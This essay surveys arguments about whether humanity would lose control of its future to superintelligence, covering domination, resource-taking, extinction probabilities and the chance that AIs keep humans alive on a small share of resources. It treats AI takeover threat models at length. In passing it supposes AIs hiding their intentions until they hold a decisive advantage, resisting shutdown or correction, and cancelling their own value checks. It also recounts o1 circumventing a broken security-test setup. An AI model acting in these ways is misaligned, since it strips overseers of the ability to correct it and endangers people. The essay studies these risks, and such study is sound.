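# Could humans still shape their own future after superintelligence?

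## What it would mean for humanity to lose its say

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told Life magazine that once computers ran a country's economy or its defences, people might lose control of them and never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance," he said, and with luck the machines might keep humans as pets. The remark appears near the end of *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a profile of a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot could push a ramp against a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the top, and it understood about 100 words of written English.

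Minsky's worry applied even if the machines were not hostile. The researchers Darrach interviewed expected planners, generals and diplomats to hand over more and more of their judgement to computers, for speed and economy and because the problems were becoming too complex for people. Programmers could instruct a computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test. Minsky also doubted that switching the computers off would be a good safeguard. He compared switching off a system that runs an entire economy to cutting off its food supply, and he thought it would leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, whose AI work he estimated was about three years behind.

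All this comes from a journalist's interview, and Minsky later said the article had misquoted him. But he had already raised the worry in his own 1966 article for Scientific American. He left open whether people could keep some sort of control over intellectually superior machines, and wrote that human activities and aspirations would be "changed utterly" either way.

To live at someone's sufferance is to keep what one has only because they have not chosen to take it away. A pet can live well this way. It may choose where to sleep, but it has no part in deciding whether the household moves abroad, whether it will have young, or how many animals of its kind there will be in fifty years. Minsky's remark raises the question of whether humans would likewise have no part in deciding the existential questions: whether humanity persists, what its members may become, and whether their lives stay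 good and meaningful.

That issue concerns what would follow if superintelligence existed, not when or whether it will exist. Minsky's timetable is a good reason to keep these questions separate. According to Darrach, Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, while more cautious colleagues allowed fifteen. Both deadlines passed without the machine, but that isn't evidence against his claim about what such a machine could do once it had control. Recent writers often argue conditionally too. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems acquire great power and asks what would then happen to people, although he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise do not assume that general AI will arrive, or that it would be uncontrollable if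 it did.

### Disempowerment with and without extinction

Superintelligence means an AI, or a population of AIs, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Superintelligence is the case with the widest gap in ability between humans and AI, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI could become hard to control well short of this level, if people deployed more limited systems widely enough or connected them to important decisions.

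Permanent disempowerment is any condition in which humanity is lastingly unable to determine its own future. Extinction would normally meet this definition, though Bales allows an odd exception in which humanity would, in a sense, still direct events because AI systems carried out a plan humans had left behind. A living population can also meet it if something else sets the terms of its existence and gives its wishes no weight, much as humans do with chimpanzees. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this could happen despite "continued biological survival and material prosperity", and without any disaster to show when it happened.

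Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group of humans would survive, even though people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some of them adapt. A prediction of permanent disempowerment doesn't require this, but it does require an explanation of why the loss of control would be permanent. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough to make it so, since a city that lets software run its traffic lights can later take the job back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements to turn to, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control.

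The word "realistic" matters there, as Minsky's plug example shows. The country in his example can still pull the plug, but doing so would be too harmful. A right to take decisions back is useful only to the extent that people can survive exercising it.

Losing control could also make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to survive now make many of the decisions that affect whether it does. Bales counts this as a safeguard, and it would disappear if AI systems with no concern for humans took over those decisions.

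### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales starts from an old distinction in political theory between power over people and power to do things. Having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and may grow rich and influential, while her patients can also do more than before. So an AI does not disempower people merely by being very capable. Whether it does depends on how it gets its power and what it does with it.

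Even power over people can be harmless. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training, decides who plays where, and expects the team to follow his instructions. He does this with the players' consent, to improve their skills and further their careers, so it would be strange to say that he disempowers them.

Domination lacks the features that excuse the coach. It means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices without answering to one's interests or views, whether or not it ever does. A worker whose right to stay in the country depends on an employer's goodwill is in this position, even if the employer is kind and has never threatened anyone. The idea that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Bales takes no side on that theory. He thinks domination in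 this potential sense would follow fairly clearly if AI systems gained the power he assumes, so he focuses on the harder question of whether they would use it.

Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing something that seems worth doing. It can happen without anyone giving orders. If a plant upstream takes so much water that a farmer's well runs dry, she loses her livelihood, even though the people running the plant may not know she exists. Bales thinks AI systems with very large goals could incapacitate humans in the same way, by using up the resources that humans need.

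Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A foreign resident who pays taxes in a town and likes living there, but can't vote, is in a similar position on a small scale. Bales applies the term to humanity as a whole. On his definition, humanity keeps its influence as long as some process in which humans play a central role still steers events, and he explicitly includes the whims of a dictator. A tyrant served by obedient AIs would therefore leave nearly everyone on Earth powerless without disenfranchising humanity. Bales treats a human group's seizure of power through AI as a different form of disempowerment, which he sets aside.

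### The scope of a decision, and the terms on which people hold it

People who disagree about whether humans would still "decide things" often have different decisions in mind. Personal decisions concern one's own life, such as whom to marry, what work to do, and whether to have children. Local decisions concern a community, such as its schools and building rules. Civilisational decisions concern the direction of humanity as a whole, such as whether it spreads beyond Earth or redesigns its own biology. Influence at one level is weak evidence of influence at another. Most people today have a great deal of say over their own careers, some over their town, and almost none, as individuals, over the course of civilisation.

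It also matters whether people's influence is granted or secured. Granted influence lasts only while a stronger party chooses to allow it, whereas the stronger party could not withdraw secured influence at will. A teenager who picks the family's holiday because her parents said she could has granted influence. If she owned the car and half the house, her influence would be more secure because her parents would have to negotiate with her.

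In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-scale civilisation. Humanity's hold on Earth could be either granted or secured in this scenario, and a visitor might not be able to tell which. It is granted if the AIs leave Earth alone out of some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy. It is secured if humans have weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that taking Earth would not be worth the losses, though this lasts only until the AIs find a way to counter the weapons.

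The line between granted and secured influence gets blurry. If an AI had a perfectly stable wish to honour human choices, the influence it allowed could last a million years and would still count as granted, because it would depend entirely on the AI's wish. A humanity that needed such an AI's permission for every large decision would be dominated but not disenfranchised, because its choices would still shape its future. Whether to call it disempowered as well depends on how much weight one gives to "able" in the question of whether humanity is able to determine its own future, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about that.

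### Faring well and having a say

People can have either welfare or influence without the other. Minsky, who feared that humans might end up as pets, also thought automation could "rehumanize" people, and Darrach describes a future in which computers free billions from routine work to spend most of their time as they please. Both outcomes could happen at once, leaving people with abundant leisure but no control over the machines that provide it.

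Conversely, humanity could keep control of every decision and still lose nearly everything else by starting a nuclear war. Minsky made a milder version of this point in the same interview. He said there was no guarantee that machines would decide in humanity's interest, but that humans have never been able to guarantee that about their own decisions either.

So evidence that people would be well off under a superintelligence is not evidence that they would have influence, and losing influence would not necessarily make them suffer or even be bad. Bales mostly leaves open whether it would be bad, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. He also considers a society in which AI systems have moral status and outnumber humans. Once such systems existed, it might be just for them to have more influence than humans, but it would not follow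 that people should welcome that outcome while they could still decide whether to create them.

### A comfortable world with three closed decisions

Suppose a superintelligence has held power for a century. People are healthy and rich. They choose their work, their partners and their beliefs, and they elect councils and parliaments that decide most public matters. But the AI alone decides whether anyone may leave Earth, whether humans may alter their own nature, and whether anyone may build a new AI. It hears petitions but does what it thinks best.

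| Scope | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yes, though most people never feel it | No, with a few doubtful cases | Does not arise |
| Local | Yes, on the same terms | No | Slight: councils govern within the three bans |
| Civilisational | Yes, and openly exercised | Does not arise | Yes, on the matters that count most |

People are dominated even if an AI restricts only a few activities, because enforcing those restrictions requires far-reaching power. An AI that can stop every unlicensed rocket and find every hidden laboratory could stop almost anything else, so people have their everyday freedoms only because the AI allows them. Someone content to stay on Earth with the body she was born with may live ninety years without interference, but she is still subject to that power.

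It is unclear whether people count as incapacitated when a ban rules out their idea of a good life. For example, a woman who has wanted to live on Mars since childhood might have food, friends and money but be banned from pursuing the one project she cares about. It is hard to guess how many such people there would be.

These three decisions determine where humans can live, what they can become, and who else can hold power. They settle many of the existential questions, even though people still make thousands of other decisions. The ban on new AIs also protects the other two bans. Bales observes that in conflicts with AI, people could use whatever systems they still controlled to narrow the gap in capability, or ally themselves with some AIs against others. In this world the existing AI has closed off both routes, which is the best reason for calling the disempowerment permanent.

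Some people would not call this disempowerment. Bales anticipates a similar objection to his galaxy scenario, in which humans can still build a flourishing civilisation. He leaves the wording partly open, because whether "disempowerment" fits depends in part on whether the situation is bad. An ordinary citizen might add that she never had a say over space policy anyway. That is true, but in her grandparents' time other humans made those decisions, and citizens could in principle argue with them, vote them out or join them.

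The verdict depends on details that the description leaves out. If humanity had agreed to the three bans, the AI maintained them for humanity's benefit, and people could repeal them at any time, the AI would look much like Allen's coach. If people had agreed to the bans but could not repeal them, the consent would by now be a century old, and the comparison would hold only for those who gave it.

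## The view that nothing would be left for humans to decide

The AI in that imagined world takes three decisions away from people and leaves thousands to them. It could take away the rest at any time, and on the bleakest view of superintelligence, this means that people there have nothing left to decide.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, approach the idea through visitors from space. Such visitors would almost certainly be far more intelligent and technologically advanced than humans, so humanity's future would "depend entirely on the content of their goals and desires". Muehlhauser and Bostrom think people are likelier to build their intellectual superiors than to meet them, and that the same would hold for machines. Call this the argument from dependence. It has three steps:

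1. A superintelligence would be so much more able than humans that it could foresee any human plan it opposed, and stop it.
2. Human choices would therefore take effect only where the superintelligence permitted them.
3. The superintelligence's goals would therefore settle the existential questions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he holds that any attempt to stop an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overcome all opposition, will fail. He also argues that an unfriendly superintelligence would keep people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and concludes that humanity's fate would then be sealed.

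### Whether it could stop every plan

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons why the gap between AI and humans might open quickly. First, computers may keep getting cheaper for years before anyone finds the software for general intelligence. Whoever finds it would then have enough cheap hardware to run huge numbers of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Second, an AI as good as people at designing AI could improve itself, and would then be better at making the next improvement. The faster this happened, the less time people would have to notice that they were losing the ability to object.

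They also doubt that people could contain such an AI, say by cutting it off from the internet, since that would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Even if one team managed it, rivals would probably be close behind and might be less careful.

The argument doesn't require a superintelligence to foresee what people will do. If a prison's walls are high enough, the guards don't have to predict each escape attempt. Similarly, people could surprise a superintelligence quite often and still fail, provided it noticed before they had done anything it couldn't reverse.

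The argument works only if the superintelligence has the means to act. An AI that has worked out exactly how to defeat a rebellion still can't do it without money, machines or people who will follow instructions. Bales names three things that would put AIs in a good position to gain power: being much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, outnumbering them, and receiving a great deal of power from them voluntarily. A superintelligence is more capable by definition. Its numbers and the power it is given depend on what people do, although an AI that far exceeded everyone at persuasion and strategy could probably gain a lot of power without waiting for people to offer it.

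The first step is weaker if there are many AIs with different goals, because one AI can't simply stop a plan that another AI backs. Bales thinks cooperation among AIs depends on whether they can do the reasoning it requires, whether humans have anything to offer an alliance, and whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. There is some reason to worry that they would, because Muehlhauser and Bostrom list transparency and coordination of goals among the advantages digital minds might have. If AIs can check each other's intentions but not a human's, they have less reason to bring humans into an alliance.

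Bales also raises a friendlier possibility, in which AIs that care about people build institutions to restrain the ones that don't. No single AI could then do as it liked with humans. But humans would depend on a coalition of AIs for their safety, and the coalition could stop protecting them.

### From permission to decision

The second step is hard to reject if you accept the first, because "permitted" covers everything the AI doesn't stop. But that also makes it a weak claim. A grandmaster watching two beginners play chess could refute every move they make, yet the beginners still decide who wins unless she joins the game. The third step therefore needs a further premise, that the superintelligence would have some reason to intervene.

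The third step also fails to distinguish between who decides and what they decide. If an AI wants humans to choose for themselves whether to leave Earth, its goals determine that humans will make the choice but not what they will choose, so humans have real influence over the outcome even though the AI granted it.

Bales finds a related mistake in a quicker argument for disempowerment. Its premises are that AIs will gain power and that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and its conclusion is that humans will lose power. The second premise is true of illegitimate power over people. But AIs are usually expected to seek power because money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, and that reason concerns only power to do things, like the cancer researcher's. So someone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how the AIs' greater capacity would harm people. According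 to Bales, the two main ways are that AIs might take control of people or take what people need.

An AI could want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both motives apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI below that range can't control people, and one above it gains little by doing so because it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, since any AI strong enough to control people might already be too strong to benefit from it. If progress is gradual, some AI may pass through the zone and control people only until it no longer has a reason to.

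Even an AI inside the zone might prefer trade to force, because war would harm the winner too and people would fight back. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk that they will fight, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then depends less on any one of them. For AI, this might mean that trade would keep the peace best in a world with only one advanced system, which would weaken the hope that rivalry among AIs will protect people. Trade could still harm people, since an AI could use economic pressure and social manipulation to control them without violence.

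Taking resources doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It would want the resources that people live on and recognise that people would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Bales quotes, put it more bluntly: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." An AI like this could ruin human life without giving anyone an order, unless it had some reason to spend resources on keeping people alive.

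How much power an AI would take depends on the scope of its goals. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One aims to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. The other aims to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The first goal is broad, so it gives the AI a use for every resource it can reach and a reason to suppress even slight human interference. The second is narrow, and an AI with only that goal would have little use for control of civilisation. The table shows what makes each kind of disempowerment more plausible on Bales's account.

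| Kind of disempowerment | If AIs control people | If AIs take resources |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | The AIs use control for their own ends; the case is simplest if force works better than trade | The AIs use the resources to gain control over people |
| Incapacitation | Broad goals, which push AIs to extract as much work as possible or to repress minor interference | Broad goals, or very many AIs that each take a little |
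| Disenfranchisement | Broad goals, or AIs with narrow goals that agree to seize control together | Broad goals, even if people keep most of Earth |

Narrow goals do not fully protect humans, as the table shows. Bales imagines a coalition of AIs that could seize civilisation so easily that they sign a binding contract to do it and then serve every member's goal. He thinks this scenario requires strong assumptions about the AIs' power and coordination. Many modest AIs could have a cumulative effect with less coordination, but he leaves that case out because he considers it too complex to model in the same paper.

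An AI's goals might also include some respect for people. Bales mentions several ways this could happen: developers might have imperfect but sufficient control over the goals, training might leave an AI with rules against harming humans, or an AI clever enough to seize power might also reflect on its reasons and come to care about human flourishing. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reject the last idea. They argue that an AI can search for effective plans for any goal, and that it is easy to find people who are intelligent and immoral.

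### Humans as the chimpanzees

Some writers illustrate the argument from dependence by comparing humans' position under a superintelligence with that of other apes under humans. Whether chimpanzees survive, and how they live, depends on whether humans want things like timber, farmland, a nature reserve or animals for a zoo. Humans form these aims without consulting chimpanzees, and mostly without wishing them any harm. Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that people might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are with people. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded, made a similar comparison with gorillas in its summary of his book. It wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

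Chimpanzees still make many decisions, however. They choose whom to groom, where to sleep and which male to back in a fight, and most humans have no opinion about these choices. If the comparison is a good guide, humans would lose control over civilisational decisions, such as whether the species survives, but would keep making many personal and local ones.

The comparison with chimpanzees may not be a good guide, because humans will have made the AI, whereas no chimpanzee helped design humans. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, this gives people the first-move advantage. Muehlhauser and Bostrom think people may be able to use it to give their successors goals friendly to human concerns, though they call this a challenging problem. An article on the Oxford Martin School's website quotes Bostrom's caution that "We may only ever get one shot at this".

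However, the makers choose the AI's goals before it becomes far more capable than humans. Suppose they get those goals slightly wrong, and people discover this fifty years later, when the gap is wide. Humanity's having made the AI gives those people no new power to correct it, unless the makers also gave it a lasting willingness to listen. So being the makers could help humanity enormously and still leave later generations with nothing to decide, depending on what the makers chose and whether those choices lasted.

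Humans can also say what they want. Grace (2023) disputes the argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans because, as her title puts it, *We don't trade with ants*. She thinks ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing off other insects and carrying adhesive into cracks. She guesses that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. People don't hire ants because there is no way to tell them about the job or the pay. Even a very simple deal, in which the ants leave the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. AIs will be able to explain such deals to humans, so the comparison with ants doesn't support the claim that AIs wouldn't trade with us.

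Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, and that this may eventually stop being true of humans relative to AI. She doubts this will happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, and expects people to keep various niche uses for a while. What happened to horses could then happen to people. Horses understood what their owners wanted well enough to do the work. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* recounts from Bostrom's book that carriages and ploughs at first made them far more productive. Then cars and tractors did the work without them. Being able to negotiate would have helped a horse only if its owner still wanted a horse or was fond of it.

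As Grace points out, a creature that has language but no skills to sell can still agree to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. That offer is worth no more than the effort it saves, which would presumably shrink as the AI became more capable. A superintelligence might also be able to predict what people want, in which case it would learn nothing by asking them and would need some other reason to care about their wishes.

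People might do better to bargain early, while AIs still depend on human money, labour and goodwill and so have something to gain from a deal. But Bostrom warns that an AI without a decisive advantage might hide its intentions until it has one, so people might not know what they were bargaining with, or that they needed to bargain at all. In Bales's Goldilocks zone, the period when human labour and threats matter most to an AI is also when it has the most reason to take control of people. And a bargain made while the gap in power is small will help people after the gap widens only if something other than human strength makes the AI keep it.

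### How much power the argument requires

Bales closes with ten claims that bear on whether powerful AIs would disempower people. Three are the claims about capability, numbers and handed-over power. Four concern goals. They are that some AIs will pursue goals, that some of those goals will be broad, that people will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing, and that the goals will give AIs reason to seek power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than peaceful cooperation, and that AIs will gain capacity in situations where doing so reduces other parties' capacity. Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true, and it wouldn't be certain even if they were.

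Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. The case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right to expect AIs that are radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit for the sake of broad goals. Bales thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, so he calls the matter unsettled. He leans towards scepticism about AI takeover because he thinks extreme claims need strong evidence.

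Part of this doubt is about whether AIs will ever become so capable, and it doesn't apply once we assume superintelligence exists. The doubt about goals remains, because an AI can be very good at achieving a narrow goal. This assumption also changes which danger is more serious. An AI far above the Goldilocks zone would have little reason to rule people, so the stronger case for total loss is that it would take the resources people need to live.

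The argument from dependence strongly supports the claim that people would have only the influence a superintelligence allowed them. This assumes only that a superintelligence could stop them. The claim that people would have no influence at all has weaker support, because it also assumes that the superintelligence's goals would either leave nothing for people or dictate how they live. Several superintelligences with conflicting goals would complicate even the first claim, because no single one could take away people's influence at will, although all of them together could.

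## The view that humans would be kept alive with a small share of the resources

A superintelligence that could take everything might leave people some resources if keeping them alive took very few and it cared about them even slightly. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov says he thinks this is likely if AI development continues on its current course. On his account, humans would survive and live well, but AIs would permanently keep almost all the matter and energy within reach.

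### Why a superintelligence might look after people

Nesov starts with why humans treat other creatures badly. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, and the cheapest way to get it hurts them. Conquered peoples often suffered for similar reasons. A superintelligence with mature technology would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to overwork them or keep them in bad conditions. But it could still neglect them, so Nesov also has to explain why it would bother to keep them.

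Part of Nesov's answer is that keeping humans alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources. Humans tend to let a species die out when saving it is hard, whether because they don't notice the harm they do, can't coordinate, or won't put up with an animal that damages their crops. A superintelligence far stronger than humans would have none of these problems. It also wouldn't need extra resources to look after humans well. A good hospital costs a city more than a bad one because skilled staff and equipment are scarce, but Nesov thinks only matter and energy would be scarce for a superintelligence. Once it had set some aside for humans, it would have no reason to run their hospitals badly.

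Nesov also thinks AIs might care slightly about people. If humans came across a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, he thinks, they wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk. AIs might feel the same about humans, because developers train language models on human writing and make at least some effort to give them good values. He adds that the first human-level AIs might delay building superintelligence until they knew how to make it share their values, which would make their regard for humans more likely to survive. One commenter on his post thinks this delay is unlikely.

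But an AI with only slight regard for humans would value their interests less than its own. It could fix almost any hardship using few of its resources, but giving people more galaxies would leave it with less for its own goals. Nesov therefore expects a shortage of matter and energy to be the only remaining hardship. In a reply to a commenter, he puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance that humans get a significant part of the reachable universe at 2%. He gives perhaps 1% to futures seriously at odds with what people would want on reflection, which leaves about 77% for his baseline. These are personal guesses rather than results from a model.

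Nesov's baseline is also less reassuring for people alive today than it first appears. He uses "the future of humanity" to mean whatever develops out of present civilisation, which might eventually include few or no biological humans. He grants that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, and he counts that as humanity having a future.

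### What a small share would rule out

A small share of matter would limit how far people could develop. Even if humans could expand their minds with computers, a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so people with only one star could never match AIs that had far more. This limit is mainly what Nesov means by permanent disempowerment. The idea is narrower than being unable to determine one's own future, since people with one star might still run their affairs there exactly as they liked.

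A small share would also limit how long people could last. After the stars burn out, everyone will have to live on what they have stored, and a small store runs out sooner. Protons may decay and black holes will evaporate, so Nesov expects that a civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end. This would matter to people who hope to live for a trillion years, though not to those who expect a normal human lifespan.

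Nesov expects a superintelligence to look after people as well as their share of the resources allows, which includes leaving them enough problems of their own to solve. He also thinks their decisions would still be their own, though that depends on a separate argument about agency.

The size of the share depends on what humans keep. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits about 150 billion metres from the Sun. At that distance, sunlight has spread over a sphere, and the Earth blocks a disc of it, so the fraction that reaches the Earth is (6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nesov takes the figure of about 4 billion galaxies in the reachable universe from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). The table is based on the assumption that each galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, all as bright as the Sun.

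| What humans keep | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | All reachable galaxies |
| One star | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | All stars in those galaxies |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 10⁻³⁰ | The output of all those stars |

The Earth receives a share of the Sun's output nearly twice as large as one galaxy's share of the reachable universe. An AI confined to the solar system would therefore give up a larger fraction of its resources by leaving the Earth its sunlight than an AI with every reachable galaxy would by giving humans a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

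### Why low cost would not be enough

Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. To leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight, the AI would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away about $77, the same fraction of the $170 billion Yudkowsky credits to him. Arnault does not send people $77 just because he can afford it.

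Trade would not necessarily help either. Yudkowsky uses the standard example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. One country is faster at making both, yet by specialising and trading it saves an hour of work and the other saves five. But in the example, both countries go on existing whatever happens. An AI that could take the Earth's sunlight would compare what people could make for it with what it could make from the same sunlight, and it would be odd if what people made were worth more.

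Yudkowsky also considers whether a superintelligence might be content with less. He thinks companies would regard an easygoing AI as a failure and build a more driven one, because hard problems like curing cancer take persistence. His example is a security test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found another flaw in the test setup, launched a new copy of the target and had that copy print the answer. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to save itself trouble.

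Yudkowsky deliberately keeps the Arnault comparison narrow. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, and that a superintelligence could keep people alive if it wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Nesov agree that this small requirement helps people only if the AI cares about them, but they disagree about how likely it is to care.

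A commenter on Nesov's post made the same comparison with billionaires. Nesov answered that billionaires ignore most small requests because there are too many to grant, whereas humanity is conspicuous and there is only one of it. The commenter replied that humanity might matter as little to a superintelligence as one stranger does to a billionaire. Nesov conceded that needing few resources "only helps up to a point", and that AIs would have to find humanity important enough to notice.

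### How much regard would be enough

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argues that a superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would kill everyone. It could burn living things for energy to get started sooner, and if it built a Dyson shell around the sun, the loss of sunlight would freeze anything it had left alone. It would also have reason to kill people because they might build another superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever.

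The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, accepts that billions of people might die but thinks the probability is closer to 50% than 99%. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of human income is about $100 a year for the whole world, and societies willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the gain in resources. He thinks such preferences are quite likely because minds tend to form their values in messy ways. He has also pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care slightly about weaker creatures.

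In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a similar figure, estimating that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of long-run resources. Most of the loss would come from slowing the AIs' industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very probably by less than a year. Nesov's figures fit this estimate. He says that every few years of delay puts about one more galaxy out of reach as the universe expands. If that means one every three years, a month's delay loses about 7 × 10⁻¹² of the total. That is still about three billion stars, so the AIs could lose far more by waiting for people to get out of the way than by giving them a star to live on.

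One commenter calls Nesov's baseline a "very fragile equilibrium", arguing that people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would get real power if AIs valued them slightly more. Whether that is right depends on how an AI weighs its goals. If it gives each goal a share of its resources, people survive and the AI keeps nearly everything, whether their share is a billionth or a millionth. If it always devotes the next star to whichever use it values most, people get nothing until supporting them becomes that use.

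An AI could also care about not killing people without caring about giving them anything. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines one that loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would never give people a star to use as they liked, but it would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. At a loss of one galaxy for every three years of delay, it would lose that many stars in about two hours. The points are invented, but they show that an AI could value human lives quite highly and still be unwilling to delay by a day to spare them.

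Soares doubts that an AI that cared slightly about humans would preserve them as they are. Even humans who love nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI fond of something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this objection. An AI's small preference for free people getting what they want would be mixed with its other preferences, and the AI could interpret "people", "free" and "want" in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, even if an AI needs to care only slightly.

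This seems a stronger objection than the one about resources. Christiano's figures make it plausible that a slight preference would decide whether people lived, but they don't show what that preference would be for. An AI trained on human writing might pick up the ordinary idea of leaving people alone, or the idea that others need improving, which also appears fairly often.

### How many people might die

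Greenblatt assumes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, without buying it from people. He guesses that about half of everyone alive would then die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts it as killing someone to scan her brain or change her into a very different person against her considered wishes, so some outcomes that Nesov would count as humanity surviving are mass killings by Greenblatt's definition.

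Most of the risk he estimates comes from industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or strip the Earth for materials. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or others who cared, such as aliens they met later, might pay them to do it. But he gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because AIs might be too impatient to wait, be too busy competing with one another, or never get round to such a minor task. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which improves the odds a little, and ends up with a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

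The other causes add less risk. He gives a 4% chance that AIs would wipe people out because they wanted to kill or transform them, and a 5% chance that the fighting or its aftermath would do so if industry hadn't. Together with the risk from industry, these add up to about 24%. Even if humanity survived, he expects about 35% of people to die from all these causes combined. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people in the fighting, because they would be less sure of winning without mass killing.

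John Clark Levin (2026) thinks this view understates how often the outcome would be all or nothing. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89% of humanity. He argues that people would fight back if AIs were going to boil the oceans, so the AIs would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths could rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner crashes, which usually kill nobody, often kill everyone when they are fatal, and rarely kill about half the passengers. He also expects some rogue AIs to be irrational, so they might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests.

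Levin's first point applies best to an AI that people could still threaten. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could use less than a trillionth of its resources to almost eliminate the risk of serious trouble from humans. If so, a superintelligence might stop a rebellion without killing the rebels, and the deadliest period could be earlier, when AIs were strong enough to try to take power but too weak to do it without killing people. None of these figures rests on data about takeovers, because there haven't been any. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and both he and Levin think moderate disagreement about the numbers shouldn't change what people do now.

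### What people could decide within their share

People's freedom would depend less on the size of their share than on what the AI cared about when giving it to them. The table compares Nesov's version with three possibilities from Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these possibilities as illustrations and expect none of them to happen.

| What the AI provides | Personal decisions | Local decisions | Civilisational decisions |
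|---|---|---|---|
| A well-run share of matter and energy | Wide, up to the limits of the share | Wide, as long as nobody can harm the AIs | How to use the share |
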